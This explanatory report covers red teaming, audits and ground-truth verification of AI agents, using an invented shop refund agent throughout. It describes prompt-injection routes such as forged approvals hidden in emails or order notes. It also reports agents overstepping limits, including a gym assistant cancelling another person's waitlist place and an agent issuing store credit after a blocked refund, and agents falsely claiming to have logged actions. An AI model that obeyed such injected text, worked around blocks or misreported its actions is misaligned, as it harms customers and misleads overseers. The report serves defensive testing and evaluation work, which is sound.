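# Adversarial red teaming and the verification of AI agents

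## What red teaming, compliance audits and ground truth are

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. It began in military exercises and spread to computer security, then to artificial intelligence when developers started asking people to make their language models misbehave. Its newest targets are AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to take actions through tools such as databases, email or payment services. Agents that browse the web, run code and operate computers already have millions of users, and the organisations that deploy them rely on tests, reviews and audits to decide whether to trust them. An agent can pass all of these and still do its job wrongly. Red teaming is one proposed remedy, though it can also become a formality.

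### One agent, three records

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as software that repeatedly sends text to a model, carries out whatever function the model's answer selects, and includes the result in the next text it sends.

In an invented example, an online shop's customer-service agent reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $200 without approval. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived cracked. The agent finds the order, a $180 purchase still within the return period, and calls the payment service. The service responds slowly, so the agent assumes the call failed and tries twice more. It then gets a confirmation, thanks the customer and closes the ticket, although all three payments went through.

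The agent's log has two time-outs followed by one completed refund of $180. At the end of the quarter, an auditor assembles a file: the shop's refund policy, a screenshot of the $200 limit, notes from a talk with the manager, and a sample of 25 completed refunds from the log, including the one for the coffee machine. Each refund has an order number, a reason and an amount below the limit, so the auditor concludes that the shop follows its policy. But the bank ledger has three payments of $180 to the same card, $540 in all.

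Nobody lied here, and the auditor did the work properly, but only the ledger shows where the money went. Ground truth is what actually happened, or would happen, established independently of the agent's own report and of any check people run on it. It is always relative to a question. The ledger provides the ground truth about the money, but it can't show whether the coffee machine was really cracked, so someone has to inspect the machine to find out.

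Engineers who test agents make the same distinction. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, separates the transcript of a test run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may tell the user at the end that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The guide also sketches a test for a refund agent, which examines the transcript for an identity check and a permitted amount, and the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund.

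The coffee-machine case could pass a test of that kind, because a refund was processed. The software company Salesforce, which also recommends inspecting the billing system rather than rereading the chat, suggests asking whether anything else changed that should not have, which would catch the error. Even with access to the ground truth, someone still has to check the records for more than the expected entry.

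Checks can also wrongly fail an agent. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in a standard test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the answer the test's designers had in mind.

### Verification, audits and red teams

Verification is any check on whether an agent's work or behaviour is what it should be. Examples include a clerk rereading ten of the agent's replies each morning, a score on a standard set of tasks, and a second AI model that grades the first. Using a second model is tempting because it is inexpensive, but Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that it can create false confidence, because the two models may make correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same cases.

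A compliance audit is a form of verification in which an auditor uses documents, samples and interviews to check whether an organisation meets a written set of requirements. The shop required that the agent issue no refund above $200 without approval, and all three refunds on the same order met that requirement. An audit can also go beyond paperwork. If the requirements had included a monthly comparison of the log with the bank ledger, the auditor would have found the missing $360 in an afternoon. An audit is limited by its list of requirements, which covers only the failures that the people who wrote it foresaw.

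In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and deliberately try to make a system fail, so that its owners can study the failure and fix it. With the shop's agent, a tester might use a copy of the system with test money, pose as a customer who never bought anything, and try to persuade the agent to make a payment. The log, audit file and ledger all cover refunds the agent has already made. The tester creates an event that has not yet happened with a real customer, which gives some ground truth about what the agent would do.

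Testers choose which events to produce based on a threat model, a statement of who might cause a failure, with what access, by what route and to what end. In one threat model for the shop, a stranger with an email address wants money for goods they never bought. In another, a warehouse worker who can edit the notes attached to an order wants refunds sent to a friend. A team that works only from the first model will not test the order notes, so even if it finds no failures, the agent may still be vulnerable to the warehouse worker.

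The blue team defends the system and repairs the flaws that the red team finds. In the shop, the blue team might include the engineer who makes the payment service reject a second refund on the same order. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, an entry in NIST's security glossary, describes a blue team that defends over a significant period in conditions that resemble real operation, and adds a neutral white team as referee.

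CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can never guarantee that none does, yet people often hear "we red-teamed it" as an assurance of safety. Suppose a certain kind of fraudulent email gets money out of the shop's agent once in a hundred independent tries. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, is then 1%. A team that sends 20 such emails has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing none succeed. A fraudster who sends 500 has an over 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

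The independence assumption also makes the agent look safer than it is. It suits a fixed test set, a list of cases written in advance that doesn't change in response to the system. A real fraudster reads each refusal and rewrites the next email, which makes the attack adaptive and probably raises its success rate.

Theory supports the same caution. NIST cites research on language models which found that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. NIST does not conclude that testing is pointless. Closing off the easy routes can make an attack require more skill or patience than most attackers have, which may be enough security for a shop with a $200 limit.

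### From war games to agents

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The modern practice took shape in the United States in the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. By the 1980s the National Security Agency had teams that attacked classified computer systems to assess them. In June 1997, in the exercise Eligible Receiver 97, one of the agency's red teams used hacking tools freely available on the internet to gain administrator control in more than 36 government networks.

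Red teamers next turned to language models, which changed the nature of their work. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models in a contest that the White House co-hosted at the hacker conference DEF CON. CSET wrote shortly afterwards that the challenges centred on getting a model to behave badly, for instance by confidently giving a wrong answer to a sum or revealing a (fake) credit card number. Contestants typed messages to the models, and the failures were text that the models wrote in reply.

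An agent fails by taking a wrong action, and its text may still look fine. The shop's agent can write a polite, accurate reply while it pays $180 to a thief. A tester who reads only the replies will miss the payment, so the test must also check the accounts. More generally, according to NIST, agents inherit the weaknesses of the models they run on, but because they also have tools, an attacker who hijacks one can make it run code or send out data.

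The best-known route is prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. It works because the model receives the shop's rules and the customer's email as one continuous text and cannot reliably tell which parts it should follow. A customer's email might therefore include, below the complaint, a sentence saying that the manager has approved a refund to a new card. According to NIST, such a sentence can be hidden in a part of the document that people cannot see, in an encoding that the model can decode, or on another page that the first text tells the agent to visit. An injected email can also instruct an agent to send copies of the email to everyone in the address book.

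This also changes who the adversary is. At DEF CON the attackers were the users, but an injected instruction can come from someone who never uses the system, in which case the users are the victims.

It also widens what a test must include. CSET observes that most exercises examine a model without the services around it, and so cannot reveal faults that arise from their interaction. The triple refund is one such fault. A slow payment service and an agent that retries are each tolerable alone, but together they cause the loss. Anthropic similarly says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its surrounding software together.

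### The dispute over the term

People use "red teaming" to mean rather different activities. The security profession uses the term most strictly. NIST's *red team* entry, from the US government's glossary for national security systems, describes an authorised group that emulates a potential adversary's attack to demonstrate its impact and show what works for the defenders. Much AI red teaming hardly meets that definition. After DEF CON, CSET relayed the view of some experts that prompting a chatbot into bad behaviour is closer to stress-testing software than to emulating an attack. CSET was particularly worried about regulation, because a law that requires red teaming without defining it leaves companies to decide what they must do to comply.

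The term "red teaming" is also used more loosely for any adversarial testing, whether or not it imitates a plausible attacker. Participants at a December 2024 CSET workshop generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, but CSET notes that some practitioners disagree because the term now covers safety tests in which nobody plays an adversary. NIST's 2025 glossary defines it as a structured effort to find flaws, "often adopting adversarial methods", which allows for tests that don't use them.

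Majumdar and his co-authors define red teaming more broadly still, as a critical examination of plans and assumptions that begins before a system is built and continues until it is retired. Lawyers and managers can carry it out as well as engineers, and its first questions include whether the problem needs AI at all. Majumdar and colleagues present this as the original purpose of red teaming, which cybersecurity and then AI narrowed into a search for flaws. The history they give doesn't fit this claim well, because the red pieces in the Prussian war game represented an enemy from the start. A better precedent is the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, which counted devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as red teams alongside mock enemies. The board called this an "expanded view"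 and acknowledged that others defined the term differently, so the disagreement predates chatbots.

The definition of red teaming affects which failures a team finds. A team that strictly emulates a fraudster would send the shop fraudulent emails. A team doing adversarial testing might also slow down the payment service on purpose, which would reveal the triple refund, a failure that involved no fraudster. Someone critically examining the plan might ask why the limit applies to each refund and not to each order, which could have prevented the loss before anyone wrote code. But a definition this wide covers almost any sceptical meeting, so nobody can count attempts, compare two exercises or say that one of them failed.

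From here on, this report uses "red teaming" in the middle sense, to mean a deliberate attempt by people or programs playing an adversary to make a system fail so that its owners can study and repair the failure. The adversary need not resemble a known criminal, and the failure need not be a break-in, so slowing the payment service counts. The report calls questioning the plan itself "critical review", which still matters to the red team because threat models often come from it.

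No definition guarantees that an exercise has any effect. If the shop's testers report that a forged approval gets money out of the agent, and the shop files the report and changes nothing, the exercise was a formality, meaning a check that people carry out and record but that cannot, or is not allowed to, change what anyone believes or does. An exercise that lets the testers examine only the agent's tone is also a formality. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "performative" when no one tracks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes. The chairman of the Defense Science Board had already called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". The board attributed this partly to teams that the bureaucracy had captured and teams that were too far removed from decision makers.

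Red teaming is itself a form of verification, and it can degrade in the same way as the checks it is meant to correct. The evidence needs to show whether and when red teaming keeps those checks reliable, so that a clean log, a good score or a satisfied auditor means that the ledger is in order.

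## Why checks drift from reality, in theory

The shop's auditor missed the triple refund because the bank ledger wasn't on the checklist. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that such misses will multiply as agents take on more work, however good the auditors are. They argue briefly, in a chapter of advice to companies, that red teams are needed to keep verification "tethered to ground truth". Their reasons are that a checker that shares the agent's assumptions or data will inherit its failures, and that institutional incentives often turn independent audits into "performative compliance".

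The claim about shared blind spots needs statistical evidence, while the claim about incentives needs evidence of how organisations behave. Both assume that checking an agent's work takes more resources than getting the agent to do it.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* lines up all the tasks in an economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and gives each task two costs. The cost to automate, c_A, is the cost of having an agent do the task. In the simplest version it equals the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power, so doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify, c_H, is the cost of having a human expert establish whether the agent did the task properly:

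c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

Here w is the expert's wage, S_nm is the expert's accumulated experience, and t_fb is the feedback latency, the time until the true outcome is known. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. The latency multiplies the wage because the expert remains responsible for the result as long as it could still hide a mistake, even if reading the file took an hour.

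More computing power doesn't reduce the time a person needs to check a task. Experience does, but experienced people are expensive. Suppose wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5. An expert with four times the experience then checks the same task in a quarter of the time but earns eight times as much per hour, so the check costs twice as much. The paper also predicts that experience will become scarcer, because agents are taking over the junior work that used to provide it.

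A firm gives a task to an agent when c_A is below the wage it would otherwise pay. It can afford to have the result checked when c_H is below B, the most it will spend on safety. The verified share, s_v, is the share of the agents' work that the firm can afford to have checked. As computing gets cheaper, firms give agents more tasks, but the set of tasks they can afford to check stays the same.

Much of the unchecked work will be fine. To estimate how much is not, the authors use a quantity they call X_A, the latent risk:

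X_A ≈ (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

L_a is the volume of agent work, and τ (tau) is alignment, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely that work follows what people wanted. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds a year and gets 98% of them right (τ = 0.98), and the shop checks a fifth of all refunds (s_v = 0.2). Then X_A is 0.02 × 0.8 × 10,000, or 160 wrong refunds that nobody has checked. They look the same in the log as the correct ones. If the volume doubles and the shop hires no more checkers, s_v falls to 0.1 and X_A rises to 360, so the risk grows faster than the work. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray quotes Catalini describing this backlog as "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes".

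The formula is bookkeeping, and the paper does not estimate τ or s_v for any real firm. The formula also assumes that errors are as common in checked work as in unchecked work. But firms tend to check whatever is easiest to check, and an agent may make more errors in the rest. For example, if the shop's agent gets 5% of the 8,000 unchecked refunds wrong, X_A is 400.

Checking can also take less effort than the model suggests. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how firms will use agents, agrees that agents make work easy to produce but not equally easy to defend. It adds that where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools, it should get easier as the tools improve. The shop could write a script that compares the log with the bank ledger every night, which would reveal a triple refund within a day without an expert. The model fits better where no such record exists,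 such as when the shop needs to know whether the coffee machine was really cracked.

### When one AI checks another

In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, the cost of checking tasks with a second AI model falls towards zero as computing power grows, so nearly every task comes within the budget and the measured s_v rises.

Suppose the shop's agent gets 200 of its 10,000 refunds wrong. Human checkers examine 2,000 refunds at random and catch all the errors in that sample, about 40, which leaves about 160. The shop then replaces the checkers with a model that reads 9,000 refunds. The measured s_v is now 0.9, and the formula gives a latent risk of 20. But the new model, like the agent, treats a time-out as meaning that no money moved, and it passes 95% of the wrong refunds it reads. It reads about 180 of them and catches 9, so about 191 wrong refunds remain, roughly a fifth more than when people did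 the checking.

Catalini, Hui and Wu reach a similar conclusion by a different route, in which alignment itself declines. Human oversight maintains alignment, and the gap between what agents can do and what people can check erodes it, until it settles at

τ = T_nm / (T_nm + ηΔm)

where T_nm is the time people spend on oversight, Δm is the gap, and η (eta) is how readily agents drift from what people want. If oversight is 49 times as large as the drift term ηΔm, τ is 0.98. When AI does the checking, the authors multiply η by a "correlation penalty" for shared errors. With a penalty of 10, τ falls to 49/59, or about 0.83. Even if every AI check counts as a real one, so that s_v is 0.9, the latent risk comes to about 170, which is more than the original 160.

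The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty, which the authors assume to be much greater than 1 but do not measure. With a penalty of 5, the same calculation gives about 93, and the AI checker is an improvement. The argument needs evidence that shared errors are large, and there is some evidence that they at least exist. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models answering questions about medical images accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that AI checkers have more trouble spotting errors made by stronger models, partly because weak models contradict themselves.

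Adding more checkers may not help much. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a theory of answers that must pass several AI checks in a row. Suppose each checker misses one wrong answer in five. If the misses are independent, three checkers in a row let through only 0.8% of wrong answers (0.2³). But in the theory, the chance of a miss depends on the error, because some errors are obvious to every checker and others to none. In the extreme case, every checker misses the same fifth of the errors and catches the rest, so thirty checkers in a row let through 20% of wrong answers, just as one does.

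Real checkers presumably fall somewhere between these cases, and the theory simplifies by reducing everything they share to one number per error. Its practical advice is to measure a checker on the agent's own errors, because a checker that is excellent at catching errors someone else invented may still miss the ones its agent tends to make. Catalini and his co-authors recommend checkers built on different models for the same reason. A human adversary probably shares even fewer blind spots with the agent than a different model does.

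### Goodhart's law and decoupling

Better checkers won't solve the problem if an organisation has reasons to prefer a good result to a true one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* states Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose the shop pays its manager a bonus for the share of refunds that have an order number, a reason and an amount below the limit. The engineers adjust the agent's instructions until every record has all three. The agent now fills in a reason whether or not the customer gave one, so an auditor learns less from the records than before, even if nobody cheated.

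*Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of AI training in which a model earns a reward whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer. The harm from a faulty checker depended less on how often it erred than on whether the model could find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but training stalled or collapsed when the model could learn which wrong answers the checker would accept. A checker that is wrong at random 10% of the time may therefore be safer than one that is wrong 1% of the time in a way the model can exploit at will.

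The survey compares only the direction of these effects, because the studies used different models and budgets. A deployed agent also differs from a model in training because nobody retrains it after each audit. But the shop's engineers rewrite its instructions and choose its next version partly by its scores, which creates a weaker pressure of the same kind. The survey concludes that a checker's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its accuracy during training, and recommends probing the checker adversarially.

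Goodhart's law explains how a useful measure becomes less reliable when people pursue it. Sociologists have also described checks that had little connection with the work to begin with. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many departments, procedures and techniques because the law, the professions and public opinion expect them. They make an organisation look responsible and protect it against claims of negligence, whether or not they improve the work. Following them closely can even interfere with the work, so organisations keep the formal structure but let actual practice depart from it, and "a logic of confidence and good faith" replaces inspection.

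This separation between policy and practice is called decoupling. Suppose the shop's policy requires a manager to approve unusual refunds, and the manager clicks "approve" on all sixty at the end of the day without reading them.

Bromley and Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that this gap between policy and practice distracts attention from a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, in which people follow the policy but it fails to achieve its purpose. A more conscientious manager might read all sixty refunds and still approve the triple refund, because the screen shows the log and not the ledger. An auditor who checks whether managers read the refunds would catch the careless manager and pass the careful one, although both approved the triple refund. Bromley and Powell expect organisations with this second gap to become more complex,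 reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals.

Decoupling, the separation of policy from practice, doesn't require bad faith. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where firms responded locally, without coordination across the company, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without intent. An organization can therefore end up with an empty check through muddle alone, which the phrase "performative compliance" obscures by suggesting a deliberate performance.

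Red teaming can drift from reality too. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) apply both kinds of decoupling to it, as background to their interviews with red teamers. A company that fears for its reputation has reason not to disclose what a red team finds, and may adopt a safety policy without putting it into practice. And because it is hard to tell whether a test measures the risk that matters, a team can follow the whole procedure and still miss the real risks. This is a difficulty for Catalini, Hui and Wu, who recommend red teaming as a remedy for the same problem.

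### What an adversary adds

An auditor who takes a random sample mostly sees typical cases. A red team looks for the cases most likely to fail and uses the system's response to each attempt to choose the next one. Suppose that for one refund in 10,000, the payment service is slow enough to make the agent pay twice. A random sample of 25 refunds has about a one in 400 chance of including such a case. A tester who deliberately slows the service down can see the double payment within hours.

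A tester's findings are also easy to confirm. Someone can verify that a tester extracted $180 from a test account by looking at one balance, whereas verifying that the agent handles refunds properly requires examining many refunds and waiting for complaints. In the cost formula, the red team shortens the feedback latency because it doesn't have to wait for a real theft, and reading the result takes little expertise. Catalini, Hui and Wu do not make this argument, though their model supports it better than their direct comments on red teams do.

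The saving applies only when the team finds a weakness, since red teaming can't prove that none exists. CSET therefore recommends treating its results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, which might change with a new model or new testers. A finding also refutes only the claim it contradicts. If the shop claims only that fraud costs it less than 0.1% of its refunds, a single successful attack doesn't refute that claim.

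### How much a clean result is worth

Finding no failures is still some evidence of reliability, and in simple cases one can calculate how much. Suppose a tester draws n cases at random from the agent's ordinary work and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 failures in a year of 10,000 refunds. After 25, the size of the auditor's sample, it could still be as high as about 11%.

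Even these figures hold only if the checker recognises a failure when it sees one. The triple refund was in the sample, but the shop's auditor passed it, so the 25 clean results put no upper limit on the rate of that failure.

The bound also applies only to cases like the ones the tester drew. Suppose a certain forged approval always gets money out of the agent, but no honest customer would ever write it. The failure rate is then zero on ordinary emails and 100% for a fraudster who knows the wording. Testing randomly chosen emails from honest customers would never reveal this, however many were tested, which is the strongest statistical argument for having someone search for such failures.

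Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a fraudulent email works once in a hundred independent tries, a fraudster who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A shop that has seen 300 clean trials therefore can't rule out that such a fraudster will probably succeed. To be 95% confident that the fraudster's chance over 100 attempts is at most 5%, the shop would need nearly 6,000 clean trials. Those trials would also have to resemble the fraudster's emails, which is hard to guarantee if the fraudster adapts.

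A different calculation estimates how many flaws a red team has missed. Biologists use it to count fish by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose two teams test the shop's agent separately. One finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team therefore found half of the flaws the first team found. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is 30 (20 × 15 / 10). Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

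The estimate assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. Teams that think alike break this assumption, as do AI checkers that share blind spots. If both teams took the same course, they will find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low. There could be another 40 flaws in the order notes, where neither team looked, and the calculation would still give 30. If the teams agree to divide up the work, they will rarely find the same flaw, and the estimate will be too high. The estimate is most useful as a warning. When two independent teams find mostly different flaws, many more probably remain.

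### Whether the remedy has to be a red team

The step from failing audits to red teams is the weakest part of the argument. The model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* has no term for red teaming, and the paper doesn't derive the need for it. Its closest result is about how much firms will spend on checking. A company pays the full cost of its checks, but if customers and others bear part of the losses from its failures, it gains only part of the benefit, so it checks too little. This explains why checks are scarce, but not why they would be performative. The same incentive would also lead companies to spend too little on red teams.

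The paper proposes addressing that problem through liability and insurance, which make whoever vouches for an agent pay when it fails. An insurer that will have to pay for failures has a reason to find out about them beforehand. The paper cites ElevenLabs, an AI voice company that launched an insured voice agent in February 2026 after a certification process that included simulated attacks. The example shows that such arrangements exist, but not that they uncover more failures than an ordinary audit would.

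Without someone in that position, a red team faces much the same incentives as an auditor, because its client usually pays it, sets its scope and decides what to do with its report. CSET notes that a company's own predictions about the harm its model might do determine who is on the team, which scenarios they test and how developers respond. A shop that wants a clean report can tell its testers not to test the payment service. If the testers find nothing, readers of the report can't tell whether they tried hard.

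The two jobs differ in how a client can pay for them. Because a successful attack is easy to confirm, the shop can pay its testers for each failure its engineers reproduce, which gives the testers a reason to keep looking. Goodhart's law applies here too, since testers paid per finding may submit fifty variants of one trick. But paying for confirmed failures at least works against the wish for a clean report.

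A client can also change an auditor's incentives by letting a third party choose and pay the auditor, then having someone else re-check a random part of the work, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Random re-checks also let the shop estimate how often the agent goes wrong in ordinary work, which red teaming can't do. For example, the shop could trace 300 randomly chosen refunds through the ledger and back to the customers. If a red team's attacks succeed 12 times in 100, that doesn't show that 12% of refunds are wrong, because the team chose cases to make the agent fail.

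Outcome monitoring, or comparing what an agent reports with what actually happened, is an even more direct alternative to red teaming. The nightly comparison with the ledger would catch the triple refund without an adversary. It would also cover all 10,000 refunds, including failures that no tester had thought of. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) offers some experimental support from a deliberately tiny system, in which learned checkers failed under adversarial pressure and were repaired by settling their claims against real outcomes. One of the study's safeguards, an alarm for drift, failed its first test, and the paper states that no study of this size could show that the method works at scale. Still, an adversary exposed the weakness and outcome data repaired it, which suggests that the two methods work better together.

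Monitoring can detect a failure only after it happens. That is often acceptable when refunds are at most $200, and a shop that has never compared its log with its ledger should do so before it hires a red team. If the same agent could transfer $2 million or delete the customer database, monitoring would detect the failure too late to help, so someone would have to try to cause the failure on a copy of the system first.

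## How an organisation red-teams an AI agent

Before anyone attacks the shop's agent, an engineer builds a copy of it with the same model, instructions and tools. The copy has invented customers and a payment service that moves no real money, so testers can cause failures that would be unacceptable in the real shop. They have to decide which failures to look for, because they don't have time to try every possible attack.

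### Choosing the losses that matter

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on the experience of Microsoft's AI red team to recommend starting from the harm and working backwards, rather than trying a list of known attacks in turn. They advise asking what the system can do and where people will use it, listing the damage that could follow, and only then looking for ways to cause that damage. A weakness that hardly matters when a model helps someone write stories could be serious when the same model summarises patient records. Asking what the system can do also saves effort, because there is little point in testing whether a small model obeys instructions hidden in an encoding it can't read.

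The shop's manager and engineers might list four losses: money paid to people who aren't owed it, a customer's address sent to a stranger, an honest customer left without a refund, and a large bill from the model's provider because the agent kept running without doing anything useful. The testers won't spend a day trying to provoke a rude reply, because that isn't on the list.

The threat model then connects each loss to someone who could cause it. Microsoft's team describes every route to a loss by the system, the actor, the steps the actor takes, the weakness that makes those steps work, and the impact. In one of the shop's routes, the actor is a warehouse worker who writes an instruction into the notes on an order. The weakness is that the agent obeys text it finds in notes, and the impact is a refund to a friend's card. Separating these elements helps with the repair later. The shop could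 stop warehouse staff from editing notes, which would close this one route. Or it could make the payment service refund only the card the customer paid with, which would block every route to this loss.

The actor doesn't have to be hostile. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it than when an attacker extracts it. Much the same applies to the shop, which has far more honest customers than fraudsters.

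Readers can also see from a written threat model what the exercise left out, such as fraud by someone in the shop's finance department. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed how companies and researchers used the term "red teaming" and concluded that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They also drew up a bank of questions for planning an exercise.

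### Scope, access and actual permissions

Next, the testers and the shop agree on rules. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), a law firm's account of its own testing, lists what to settle in advance: test accounts, environments, limits on data, prohibited actions, conditions for stopping, and whom to contact about an urgent finding. In the shop, testers may send emails, edit order notes and slow down the payment service. They may not use real customers' details, and they must stop at once if any message leaves the test system. Stopping rules matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent may take actions that neither side planned.

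The rules should also specify how much the testers know about the agent. Testers who start with only an email address can show how hard the agent is for a stranger to defraud. If they can also read its instructions and its list of tools, they will probably find more flaws in a week, but a stranger would not be able to find some of those flaws. A report is hard to interpret if it doesn't say what the testers knew.

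Before the first attack, the testers compare what the agent can do with what the shop thinks it can do. ZwillGen finds that an agent's real capabilities are frequently broader than its intended use, often because someone added a convenient function that becomes powerful in combination with others. The shop's comparison might look like this:

| What the manager believes | What the testers find |
|---|---|
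| The agent reads customers' emails | Its account can also open the staff mailbox |
| It looks up orders | It can also edit the notes on them |
| It refunds up to $200 without approval | The payment service accepts any amount from it, and it can also issue store credit |

The last row is the most worrying. The $200 limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, so it holds only as long as the agent follows it. A limit inside the payment service would hold even if someone deceived the agent. ZwillGen says it repeatedly finds limits that exist only in an agent's instructions, along with access keys that a tool doesn't need and approval screens that a person can click through. It publishes no figures and has a commercial interest in the testing, so its account doesn't show how common these faults are. But a deployer can check for them in an afternoon, and the shop can now fix the problems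 in all three rows without having staged an attack.

### Scenarios across tools, sessions and other agents

A scenario specifies a starting situation, an actor, a goal and a forbidden result that testers can check for. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a research survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), argues for judging an agent's steps as well as its final output, since a small early error can grow into a damaging action. It says evaluators should also examine the agent's permissions and its budgets of time, money and computing. The shop therefore needs scenarios that test the agent's authority, such as a $450 claim submitted in three parts; its handling of data, such as a customer asking about a neighbour's order; and its spending, such as an exchange of messages that never ends.

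Some failures appear only over several steps. On Monday a customer asks the agent to record that the manager has agreed to future refunds, and the agent adds this to the customer's notes. On Thursday the customer asks for a refund, and the agent finds that approval on file. Each conversation looks harmless on its own. Other agents can cause similar problems. If the courier company's agent wrongly reports that a parcel is lost, the shop's agent may pay for it without asking anyone.

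A checklist helps testers notice such gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a guide to testing agents in August 2025. According to an online summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, the guide sorts tests into twelve categories, including an agent's memory, its interactions with other agents, its use of outside components and whether anyone can trace its actions afterwards. It also suggests planting a false result at an early step and following it through the later ones. The twelve categories work better as a reminder than as a complete test plan.

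Testers can also let the agent choose how to reach a goal. ZwillGen gives an agent a goal, blocks the obvious way to reach it, and watches whether the agent asks for help, stops, or treats the block as a technical problem to solve. This reveals failures that can happen without an attacker. ZwillGen retells a news story from Australia in which a gym member asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. It also cancelled another person's place on the waiting list for a full class to move the member up by one, although the member had never suggested taking someone else's place.

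The shop's testers run a similar test. Since the triple refund, an engineer has made the payment service reject a second refund on the same order. The testers slow the service down so that the first refund goes through but appears to fail. When the agent tries again, the service rejects the request. The testers then check whether the agent tells a member of staff or looks for another way to give the customer $180.

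### The record of actions and the affected system

After each attempt, the testers have the agent's reply, the record of its tool calls, and the accounts it may have changed. Reading only the reply can badly mislead them. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) tested agents for finance, health care and programming in 470 runs of 50 turns each. Some agents claimed to have logged or updated something without calling the tool that would do it, and some silently skipped compliance checks that their instructions required. Their replies still looked helpful. Bousetouane works for the company behind the testing software, which gives him a reason to stress what it can find, but these findings depend little on judgement because a program can search the record for the missing call.

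The record can prove that an agent never made a call, but it can't prove what happened after a call, as the triple refund showed. Testers therefore confirm every apparent success in the system where the loss would occur. If the agent writes "I have refunded $180 to your new card" but no money has moved, the agent is misinforming customers, which is a real fault but a different one from theft.

They also keep enough evidence for someone else to repeat the attempt. ZwillGen's list includes prompts, plans, tool calls, timestamps, configuration changes and screenshots. An engineer who can't reproduce a failure will struggle to fix it, and may doubt that it happened.

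### The shop's results, repairs and retests

A model can respond differently to the same input, so the shop learns very little from one attempt per scenario. Its testers write 12 scenarios and run each 25 times. Of the 300 attempts, 9 end in a forbidden result, an attack success rate of 3%. Eight of the nine occur in the scenario where an order note asks for the refund to go to another card. In the ninth, the agent responds to the rejected second refund by issuing $180 of store credit on top of the payment that has already gone through. The other ten scenarios produce no failures.

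The 3% means very little, because it depends on how many harmless scenarios the team happened to include. With six scenarios instead of twelve, the same nine failures would have been 6%. The warehouse worker cares only about the order notes, where the rate is 8 in 25, or 32%. If the attempts are independent, a worker who writes ten such notes has a 98% chance of at least one payment (1 − 0.68¹⁰). The 3% rate would give only 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

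To rank the two findings, the shop also needs to know how often the conditions for each arise. The store credit error can happen without anyone being dishonest, but only when the payment service is slow. If that happens for one refund in 10,000, and the shop makes 10,000 refunds a year, an agent that errs in one such case out of 25 would lose $180 about once in 25 years. The conditions for the other finding could arise far more often, because the warehouse worker can write a note every day.

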